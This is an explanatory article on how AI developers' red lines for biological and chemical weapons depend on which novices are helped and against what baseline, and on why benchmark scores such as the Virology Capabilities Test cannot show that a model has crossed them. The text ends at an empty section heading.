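# Capability red lines for AI that depend on who is helped and compared with what

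## What is a capability red line, and what do the current ones say?

A capability red line, or capability threshold, is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer has said the model calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers set these lines in safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the dangers they watch for and the steps they will take as their models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy that September. Twelve companies had one when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws based partly on them.

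Most red lines for biological and chemical weapons are defined by the help a model gives. A model crosses the line when it lets a certain kind of person do something dangerous that they could not have done, or would have done much less well, with other tools. A developer could instead set the line at a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model works through alone. Such a line might read "the model answers 80% of these virology questions correctly", and anyone with the questions could check it.

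Those other tools are the baseline, meaning whatever equipment, information and advice people would have without the model. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the baseline. If 20 of 100 people finish a task with a search engine, and 35 of another 100 finish it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This kind of line is actor-relative, because whether a model crosses it depends on who the people are, and counterfactual, because it also depends on what would have happened without the model. The same model may provide a different uplift if the people are professors instead of beginners, or if the baseline is a rival chatbot instead of a search engine.

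### Where the comparison came from

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic (2023) placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, whether by spreading capabilities, lowering costs or opening new methods of attack. Anthropic measured that increase against the existing risk from "access to search engines and textbooks".

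There was a practical reason for this. Anthropic estimated that Claude 2 and similar models already gave out information related to catastrophic misuse. Much of it was no more dangerous than what a search engine would return, and some was hard to find elsewhere but too unreliable to raise the risk much. Every leading model of 2023 would therefore have crossed a line set at "the model can give information about biological weapons". In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic counted even the ability to give instructions for building bioweapons as ASL-2, so long as the instructions were unreliable or no better than a search engine's. The company wanted to catch added danger, and it likewise defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that "wouldn't have occurred without it".

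Anthropic also excluded the spread of other companies' language models from the baseline. A model could drop back from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find by means other than those models. Without this exclusion, each developer could cite the previous developer's release as its excuse, which Anthropic called a "race to the bottom".

In an appendix, Anthropic said that to make a threat testable, it still had to clearly define the current baseline and what a significant increase in risk would look like. It expected disagreement about both. Developers have since made more progress on defining the baseline than on defining a significant increase.

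The comparison also reflects a compromise about what to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body of large AI developers, compares several kinds of threshold. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable probability and severity of harm, which is closest to what people care about but very hard to estimate. A compute threshold caps the computing power used in training, which is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. Capability thresholds fall between the two, and the Forum found them to be the most common choice for biology. Uplift wording brings a capability threshold somewhat closer to a risk threshold because it takes into account the person who would do the harm, but this requires the developer to know something about that person.

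OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes a comparison one step earlier, when it decides which dangers deserve a red line at all. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
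- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat scenario reaches that scale.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools available as of 2021 as its example.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or no feasible remedy can stop it.

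The "net new" criterion depends heavily on its phrase "as described", which OpenAI says includes the scale of the outcome, the threat actor and the cost. States have built biological weapons without AI, so a biological weapon is not in itself a new outcome, but one made by a beginner, or at a small fraction of the usual cost, might be. Nobody can tell whether a risk is new without first naming an actor, so the choice of actor affects which dangers are tracked as well as where the lines are drawn for each.

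### Five parts of a red line

Each current red line for known biological and chemical weapons (existing kinds, not new ones) can be broken down into an actor, a baseline, a task, an amount of help and a consequence for the developer.

OpenAI's line is its High threshold in the biological and chemical category. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. This wording dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework that contains it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still judged its newest model by the existing thresholds.

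The same line appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law. The framework sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Tier 1 covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or that give experts minor help. Tier 2 repeats the wording of OpenAI's High threshold. Tier 3 repeats the wording of its Critical threshold, which covers models that could enable experts to develop novel threats or could do the whole job without people.

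Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has one line, CB-1, for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has a line called CBRN uplift level 1. The Frontier Model Forum's line is a summary of what its member firms' frameworks had in common in May 2025. It isn't binding, but it is the closest thing the industry has to an agreed text.

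| Line | Actor | Baseline | Task | Size of help | Consequence of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | "Novice": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful"; undefined | High-standard security, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 2 (2026) | As above | As above | As above | "Meaningful"; undefined, but with examples | No deployment unless safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level |
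| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, e.g. undergraduate STEM degrees | Not stated | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | "Significantly"; undefined | Maintain or improve the existing ASL-3 protections |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 (2026) | Low to medium resourced actors; skill not stated | No generative AI | "Reference scenarios"; not listed | Enough for additional expected harm "at severe scale"; no figure | Recommended security level, plus a safety case and review before outside release |
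| Frontier Model Forum, consensus (2025) | Individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise | "Other available resources"; no date | Obtain, produce or deploy biological threats | "Significantly"; undefined | Further assessment or further safeguards, at the firm's discretion |

Every row has at least one gap. No developer gives a number for the size of the help. The actor looks like the most settled part, which is why it deserves a closer look.

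### Who counts as a novice

All of these texts refer to some kind of non-specialist, but the three developers describe different people. A mechanical engineer with a bachelor's degree and no biology since school matches Anthropic's example of an undergraduate STEM degree (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). Whether the engineer is also a novice under OpenAI's definition depends on the meaning of "relevant", which OpenAI does not explain. A technician with no degree and two years in a biology laboratory seems to fit OpenAI's definition well, but is a borderline case under Anthropic's, which gives the degree only as an example of a basic technical background.

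Google DeepMind defines its actor by resources. An experienced biologist with little money would presumably count as a low-resourced actor, while a rich amateur might not. The company probably didn't mean this literally, but anyone testing a model against the line would have to decide which people to recruit, and the text doesn't specify how skilled they should be.

The Frontier Model Forum compared six firms' wordings, and the other three add to the variety. Amazon's actor is anyone who is not a subject-matter expert, which, read literally, includes a physicist with a doctorate. Meta wrote of small cells of people with low or moderate skill. Microsoft's framework distinguishes two kinds of novice. A model reaches the High level if it gives meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled actor, such as one with a STEM education, in making a known weapon. It reaches the Critical level if it significantly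 lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor. Anthropic's typical novice is therefore Microsoft's medium-skilled actor, and a model that met Anthropic's line might be one level below the top of Microsoft's scale.

Microsoft's ordering makes sense if a red line depends on whether a person can finish the job. People who know less at the start need more help from the model, so a model must be more capable to cross a line set for the wholly untrained than one set for graduates. Uplift, the improvement the model makes to a person's performance, need not follow the same order. A graduate may already manage part of the work from textbooks, which leaves less for the model to add, while a complete beginner may fail with or without it. Uplift could well be greatest for people somewhere in between. Broadening or narrowing the definition of "novice" can therefore move a model closer to the line or further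 from it, and it is hard to tell in advance which.

Time and money are also part of the description of the actor. The earlier Anthropic line that the Forum reproduces, then called CBRN-3, specified attackers with funding, up to one year to invest and no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic's 2026 wording specifies no budget or time limit, and neither does OpenAI's. A person with a year and some funds can take courses, buy equipment, fail and try again, so testing the same person for an afternoon would not represent the actor described in the earlier line.

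Press coverage has tended to describe people with even less expertise than the policies do. When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its next models might reach the High level, Fortune (2025) described the people who would be helped as "individuals with no scientific background". OpenAI's framework refers to people with a basic, relevant technical background. The news report therefore suggests a more dramatic line than the one in the policy, and one that a model would probably reach later.

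### Which tools the novice already has

OpenAI sets the most definite baseline, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The Frontier Model Forum gives the main argument for fixing a year. If the baseline moves with the technology, each new model is compared with slightly older ones and looks like a small step, but the steps can add up to a large and dangerous increase that no single comparison reveals. The Forum also gives the counterargument that, as the world changes, a fixed baseline may become too inflexible to describe the risk people actually face. It left the choice open, and its consensus wording, "other available resources", could mean either a fixed or a moving baseline.

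In a footnote, Google DeepMind sets the baseline for all its misuse lines as a world "without generative AI", rather than the world at a fixed date. This excludes rival chatbots from the baseline, as Anthropic did in 2023, but lets other tools improve over time. The baseline is harder to apply than it looks because search engines now return AI-written answers, so an experimenter would have to artificially create a group with today's internet but no generative AI.

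A model could fit two of OpenAI's tiers at once, because the tiers use different baselines. OpenAI compares Tier 1 models with public information and search engines, without giving a year, and Tier 2 models with the tools of 2021. If good scientific help has become freely available since then, some of it from other AI models, a new model could offer minimal advantage over what is public today, which fits Tier 1, and still offer meaningful help relative to 2021, which fits Tier 2. Presumably the higher tier would apply, but the document has no rule for this case.

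Anthropic has moved in the other direction, from a stated baseline to none. The baseline was search engines and textbooks in its 2023 policy, and online resources at their 2023 level in CBRN-3. The current CB-1 row uses the words "significantly help" without a baseline, although a footnote to the neighbouring CB-2 row gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example. The omission is consistent with the rest of the rewritten policy. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and that it prefers to ask developers for a strong argument. It concedes that under this approach, parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

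### What the help is for, and how much is enough

The red lines differ in which tasks they cover. The Frontier Model Forum's line covers help to obtain, produce *or* deploy a biological threat, and CBRN-3 also used "or". CB-1 concerns people who create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. On a plain reading, a model that helped only with production could cross the older CBRN-3 line but not the newer CB-1 line. OpenAI's line covers creation but not deployment. The Forum cautions that information may not be enough for a person who still lacks a laboratory or the materials, and this applies to all of these lines.

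The lines also differ in the weapons they cover. OpenAI's includes both biological and chemical threats, but the company gives priority to biological evaluations because the potential harm is greater, and uses them as indicators for the whole category. A judgement that a model has reached High for chemical weapons may therefore rest mostly on biological tests.

The red line also leaves the scale of harm unclear, because OpenAI uses the same sentence in two documents that define serious harm very differently. The *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 100 people would meet only the second definition, but the phrase "known biological or chemical threat" could describe a threat of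 either size.

Developers use similar words to describe how much help crosses a red line, but they have no shared way to measure it. The Frontier Model Forum observed that all its members' thresholds used "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that each developer must therefore use its own judgement. It saw this as an obstacle to comparing companies' findings and suggested that the industry try to agree on a meaning, but the wordings above show no sign that it has.

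OpenAI comes nearest to filling the gap, with its Tier 2 examples. They describe a model that gives accurate and detailed information, much as a conversation with a subject expert would. A non-specialist would struggle to find this information on the open internet or in manuals, and it makes successful troubleshooting possible. The examples help by ruling out a model that merely summarises textbooks. But they mostly describe the quality of the model's answers, which an expert could grade without testing any novices, whereas the line itself is about what novices manage to do.

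In 2025 Google DeepMind's line still had the familiar form, with a model that could "significantly assist" a low-resourced actor. That September Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats. The current line omits "significantly", and the test is whether uplift results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of each possible event multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over all the events. This test is closer to a risk threshold, since expected harm can in principle be expressed as a number.

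It is also ambiguous. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%. The additional expected harm is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. If "severe scale" describes the attack, the model has crossed the line. If it describes the expected harm, 10 deaths is probably too few. The first reading seems more natural, since Google DeepMind has also added a lower "tracked" level for attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". But the first reading sets no minimum for the rise in probability, so taken literally, any increase would cross the line.

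### What the developer then does

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. Current policies mostly set milder consequences, at least for known weapons. OpenAI requires strong security once a model reaches the High level, and strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. It requires a halt in development only at the Critical level.

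Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-1, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include classifiers that automatically filter users' requests and the model's answers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security measures against theft. Its recommendation to the industry is more demanding. It says developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. The standard is also a comparison, and again Anthropic specifies neither the baseline nor how large an increase would be significant.

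When a Google DeepMind model crosses the line, this triggers a recommended level of security against theft and a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept the remaining risk before the model is released outside the company, and it may consider what other public models can do. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. The company therefore leaves generative AI out of the baseline when it assesses whether a model has crossed the line, but may include it when deciding whether to release the model.

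## What quantity does such a red line define, and why does no benchmark report it?

The uplift in these red lines is what statisticians call a treatment effect, the difference between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it. The standard definition shows what a developer would have to measure and which choices the current wordings leave open.

### The effect of a model on a person

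For one person attempting one task, let Y(1) be the result with the model and Y(0) the result with the baseline alone, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The model's effect on this person is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if the model turns a failure into a success, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it turns a success into a failure. Nobody can observe this number, because a person can't make the same first attempt both with and without the model.

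Researchers get around this by studying many people. If they decide at random who works with the model, the two groups should be alike in other respects, and a gap between their success rates that is too large to be chance is probably due to the model. Written as a difference, uplift is

average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

and a model crosses the red line if this exceeds some chosen size.

The average always covers a particular kind of person. *Orthogonal Uplift Learning with Permutation-Invariant Representations for Combinatorial Treatments* (2026), a paper on predicting how different people respond to a treatment, has a notation that makes this explicit:

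τ(x; t₁, t₀) = E[Y(t₁) − Y(t₀) | X = x]

E means the expected value, x describes the people, t₁ is the treatment and t₀ is what they would have had instead. In a red line, x describes the actor, t₁ is access to the model, t₀ is the baseline, and Y measures success at the task.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, recommends that researchers fix the population, treatment, comparator and outcome before they collect any data. Together these define the estimand, the quantity a study aims to estimate. Most current red lines leave at least one of the four unspecified. Two careful teams could therefore test the same model against the same line and correctly report different answers, because they measured different quantities.

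The paper also avoids the word "uplift" where it can, because the word presupposes an improvement. The objection is fair, since AI could make at least some people do worse on some tasks. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers noticed that the AI gave volunteers false details about the laboratory equipment, which confused them badly.

"With the model" can mean that people were offered the model or that they used it. Suppose researchers offer a model to 100 people, only half use it, and using it raises a person's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The average effect of the offer is 10 points, while the average effect among those who used the model is 20. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting both. The effect on users seems more relevant to a red line, since somebody determined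 to do harm would presumably use the best tool available.

### Differences and ratios

The definition above subtracts one success rate from the other. Dividing them is just as natural, and it can reverse the answer.

Suppose that a model answers 80% of the questions on a test about repairing mechanical watches. Group A consists of people who mend clocks as a hobby, and group B of people who have never opened a watch. The task is to get a stopped watch running again. These figures are invented:

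| Group | Success with baseline | Success with model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hobbyists | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| B, beginners | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |

The model helped the hobbyists more in percentage points, but it multiplied the beginners' success rate by more. It would cross a red line of "a rise of at least 5 points" only for hobbyists, and one of "at least three times the success rate" only for beginners. Developers actually use the words "significantly" and "meaningful", which are compatible with either measure.

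Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio, U, as the standard measure. U is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. They argue that it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can compare studies that score accuracy, speed or quality. It also suits rare events. If the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, the increase is half a percentage point, but there are six times as many successes, which could matter a lot if each success is a disaster.

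A red line based on the ratio can be impossible to cross for people who already succeed often. Vaccaro and colleagues give U = 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. If a developer adopted 5 as a red line, no model could cross it for people who already succeed more than 20% of the time, because their success rate would have to exceed 100%.

The other difficulty is that U is infinite when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a flag for a novel capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. That is sensible if people truly had no chance without the model, but a trial can only show that nobody in a small group succeeded. If 20 people try without the model and all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If one of 20 people with the model then succeeded,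 U would be infinite, though the difference might be due to luck.

A ratio of scores may also differ from a ratio of successes. Suppose graders give one written plan 2 points out of 10 and another 4, but neither plan would work. The ratio of scores is 2, while the chance of success is zero in both cases. Because U has no units, it looks more comparable across studies than it is.

A developer that publishes both success rates, with the uncertainty in each, lets readers calculate either the difference or the ratio. But a red line has to specify which one it uses, and the better choice may depend on the danger.

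### Tasks with many steps

Making a weapon, like most difficult projects, takes many steps, and small improvements at each one can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose a task has five steps that must all succeed, and success at one doesn't change the odds at the others. If a person has a 60% chance at each step, the chance of finishing is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of finishing is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Improving the chance at each step by a sixth has more than doubled the chance of finishing.

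The effect of adding steps depends on the unit again:

| Number of steps | Success at 60% per step | Success at 70% per step | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 16.8% | 9 points | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 2.8% | 2.2 points | 4.7 |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.08% | 0.08 points | 22 |

The ratio keeps growing as the task gets longer, while the difference shrinks towards zero. At 20 steps, people are 22 times as likely to succeed with the model, but even then fewer than one in a thousand finishes. The same result could therefore be used to alarm the public by quoting the ratio or to reassure it by quoting the difference.

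In real tasks, one step is often much harder than the rest. If the model raises the chance of success on four steps from 60% to 70% but the fifth stays at 1%, overall success goes from 0.13% to 0.24%, and nearly everyone still fails. If the fifth step is impossible for the people in question, the model's help with the other four makes no difference. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) applies this reasoning in what it calls bottleneck assessments, which test whether a model has the particular abilities that experts believe would remove the main obstacles. The usefulness of these tests depends on how well the experts have identified the obstacles.

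The steps are rarely independent. A careful, well-organised person is more likely to succeed at all of them, so people who get through the first step tend to do better than average at the second. The group's overall success rate is then higher than the product of its average success rates at each step, and can't be calculated from those averages alone.

People can also retry failed steps. If everyone in the five-step example gets up to three attempts at each step, with the same odds each time, the baseline success rate rises from 8% to 72%, and the rate with the model rises from 17% to 87%. The difference grows from 9 points to 15, but the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.2. The time an actor has for retries can therefore change the result as much as the model does.

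A single pass or fail at the end of a trial discards much of the information the trial produces. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for measuring success at several key points along a protocol, ideally a modular one, instead of testing only whether uplift occurred. These measurements would show where people get stuck and whether the model helped them there or only at steps they could already manage.

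### Averages and the few people who matter

Two models could have the same average uplift and pose very different risks. Suppose one model raises everybody's chance of success by 3 percentage points. Another makes no difference to 95 people in every 100, but raises the other five from 10% to 70%. Its average uplift is also 3 points (5 × 60 ÷ 100 = 3). If the people who would attempt an attack resemble those five, the second model raises their chance of success by 60 points, 20 times the average.

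A model can also help some people when its average effect is zero. If 30 people in 100 succeed with the model and 30 in 100 succeed without it, the model may have affected nobody, or it may have helped 30 who would have failed and misled 30 who would have succeeded. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that averages near zero can hide large effects in subgroups, and that finding those effects takes a much bigger trial. In one of its examples, a trial designed to detect a moderate average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference between novices and experts.

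This matters more for misuse than for most uses of AI. An employer who buys a model for 1,000 office workers cares about the average worker. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that research on malicious use focuses on the worst case, the uplift for determined bad actors, and that findings about ordinary human-AI collaboration may not apply there.

The people at the top of the range may not be novices. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, suggests that the first offenders will be people who were almost capable without AI and "merely got a little extra help". This is a guess, with no known cases to check it against. If it is right, a trial of typical novices would measure uplift for mostly the wrong people. It would also be hard to prove afterwards that the model had made the difference, since such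 a person might have succeeded anyway.

Against this, there are far more novices than near-experts. The number of extra successes that a model causes in a group is

number of people who try × (success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline)

Suppose that 1,000 hobbyists and 100,000 beginners each try to repair a watch. The model adds 100 repaired watches among the hobbyists (1,000 × 10%) and 3,000 among the beginners (100,000 × 3%). The beginners gain less per person, but they account for nearly all the extra repairs because there are 100 times as many of them.

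For weapons, the number that matters is how many people would seriously try, which is a small and unknown share of the population. A model might increase that number by persuading some people that a project is feasible, even if each attempt is no more likely to work. A trial can't detect this, because the researchers decide how many people make the attempt. Most of the red lines in the table concern the effect on each person and omit the number of people. Google DeepMind's line is the exception because it refers to additional expected harm, which nobody can calculate without a figure for attempts.

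### What a benchmark score contains

A benchmark score is the share of questions that the model gets right. It depends on the model, the questions, and details such as the prompt and the tools that the evaluators allow. Measuring uplift requires comparing two conditions, but a benchmark has only one, with no user and no baseline.

No formula can calculate uplift from a benchmark score alone. In the watch example, the model had one score, 80%, but its uplift was different for hobbyists and beginners. A formula that used only the score would give the same answer for both groups, so it would be wrong for at least one. A score can still be a useful clue about uplift for a given group, task and baseline, but someone has to establish that connection by studying people.

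Without that study, a model with a high score may still provide no uplift. Beginners may fail to repair watches because their hands aren't steady enough, in which case perfect advice won't help, or they may already succeed by following a video. A model that scores low because it knows little about watches overall may still provide high uplift if it is reliable on the one step where most beginners get stuck.

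Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, AI working alone, and people working with AI. Uplift is a comparison between the first and third conditions, but a benchmark covers only the second. They include AI working alone because it helps show whether the people working with AI contributed anything or simply passed on the model's output.

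Results that lack this comparison are sometimes described as "uplift" too. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it asked experts to rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. These ratings refer to a baseline, but the experts had to imagine it, and their judgments varied with the rater even though all three chemists used the same model.

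### The Virology Capabilities Test

One objection is that some benchmarks do include people. The clearest example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter announcing the test, describes 322 questions that virologists with doctorates wrote and checked. Many include images. The questions were meant to be "Google-proof", requiring tacit and visual knowledge that people pick up in a laboratory, not facts they could look up. They cover methods that could serve either medicine or misuse, such as isolating viruses and growing tissue cultures, and leave out overtly hazardous material.

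Human virologists averaged 22.1%, while the best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. When compared with each virologist on questions from that person's own specialty, o3 did better than 94% of them.

Models have improved since then, though more slowly than that first gap might suggest. In SecureBio's April 2026 test, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, above every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the next OpenAI model that summer. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 57.8%, excluding questions the model refused. This was the highest score SecureBio had seen. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in Anthropic's own test the same month.

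These last few points probably mean little. Anthropic had recently updated the software it used to run the VCT, and the update reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% under the old version, while Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59% under the new one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for its CB-1 line. It counts a VCT score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, but o3 had nearly doubled that by 2025, so the cut-off no longer helps to distinguish between leading models.

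There is an intuitive case for treating such results as evidence of uplift. Someone who can consult an expert virologist is surely better placed than someone who can't, and a model that beats virologists at troubleshooting seems like an expert who is always available. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes roughly this argument. It stresses that 57 virologists helped develop the test and that the questions reflect problems people meet in real laboratories, and it warns that AI risks "turning amateurs into capable threat actors".

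But the VCT compares experts working alone with models working alone, whereas the red lines compare novices who have a model with novices who don't. If a model beats the experts, a developer can conclude that it has valuable help to offer, but not how much of that help a novice could turn into finished work. There are several reasons to expect that a novice could use only part of it.

One reason no benchmark reports this quantity is that by the time a question is asked, a virologist has already noticed that something is wrong, chosen the relevant details and supplied the right image. A novice has to do all of this before the model can help, and may not realise that an experiment has failed until much later.

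The novice must also judge the answers. A model that scores 58% gets 42% of the questions wrong, and its wrong answers may sound as confident as its right ones. Anthropic observed that users of Claude Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors forward. The same answers therefore help an expert more than a beginner, and a benchmark score doesn't measure that difference.

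SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where a model can find a weakness, write the code and run it. In biology, a person still has to do the physical work of getting the materials and equipment and carrying out the protocol. For this reason, SecureBio expects dangerous capability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, without a single clear threshold.

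The VCT seems to measure something other than the ability to complete a project. Virologists grow and study viruses for a living, yet they get more than three-quarters of its questions wrong. The questions are deliberately hard, so a low score doesn't make somebody a poor virologist. A model that gets most of them right still can't do a virologist's work without somebody's hands or a machine. A model's lead over experts on the VCT is therefore a poor guide to how the two would compare on a whole task.

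The VCT is still informative. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports the view of the test's developers that expert-level troubleshooting of such methods is itself a dual-use technology, with both beneficial and harmful uses, and that public systems shouldn't offer it without restrictions. That view supports a different kind of red line, based on what the model knows, which an AI developer could accept without ever measuring uplift. But a VCT score can't show that a model has crossed a red line about novices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes results on a newer version of the test, says the VCT measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

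Researchers could turn the VCT into an uplift trial by giving its questions to novices and letting half of the novices use a model. This would produce a treatment effect, with a population and a baseline. But the trial would measure help with answering virology questions, and the red lines concern people making weapons.

### How far the scores are from real risk

Several recent reviews have examined this gap, and it is the main theme of Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, drew on hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The review covers benchmarks, uplift trials, tests of DNA suppliers' screening, experiments on removing dangerous knowledge from models, and developers'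 safety frameworks. Turner thinks much work remains to connect scores to risk.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examined the biological evaluations of eight AI developers. Public benchmarks were the most common kind, and models had quickly reached the top of the scoring range on all of them, including those designed to test practical laboratory skills. Epoch AI found it hard to say what these scores implied about real risk, because benchmarks almost always miss some of the complications of real work.

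A question stops helping to tell models apart once most of them get it right. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this for the research institute RAND in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. Among the tasks that still do, recent gains were concentrated in difficult ones that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk. This counts against the idea that models are only getting better at trivia, but the relevance of those tasks is still a theory that can't be tested without evidence about people.

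SecureBio, which writes many of these benchmarks, says the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood". In its essay on the hierarchy of evidence, it ranks benchmarks above theoretical arguments but below real-world uplift studies, and treats actual attacks and near-misses as the most conclusive evidence. A score can be too high if the answers leaked into the model's training data, or too low if a motivated user could get more out of the model than the evaluators did, for example by giving it better tools.

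SecureBio also warns that steady progress on a benchmark could come before a sudden jump in usefulness, as happened with AI agents that write software. One explanation is that success rates multiply across the steps of a task. On a ten-step task, raising the success rate at each step from 70% to 90% raises overall success from 3% to 35%. A benchmark that tested the steps separately would show the 20-point improvement but not the rise in overall success.

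The essay still defends benchmarks, mainly because they are cheaper than uplift studies. Developing a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs much less, whereas an uplift study large enough to give a clear result costs millions. Benchmarks can also help rule out a danger. If a model does badly even when evaluators have tried hard to get the best from it, and clearly lacks some necessary knowledge, it probably can't pass that knowledge on to anybody. Leading models now beat every expert on the VCT, so it can no longer be used to rule out danger from them. The essay also notes that mistakenly ruling out a danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm.

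SecureBio wants to combine the two methods by looking for "correlates of uplift". Researchers would record how people in a trial used a model, identify where its advice helped or failed them, and find benchmark questions that test the same abilities. They could then run those questions on each new model without repeating the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues propose doing this statistically, with a regression that predicts U from a weighted combination of benchmark scores. They would keep new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worryingly high.

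Both proposals depend on trials that mostly have not taken place. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks. The tasks range from planning an attack to solving cybersecurity puzzles, and four of the evaluations don't report how many people took part. That is too little data to fit a reliable regression. Even a good regression would apply only to the kind of people, task and baseline in its trials. One fitted to undergraduates with search engines might be badly wrong for experienced biologists, or for undergraduates who already have last year's model.

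## What have trials found when novices work with and without a model?

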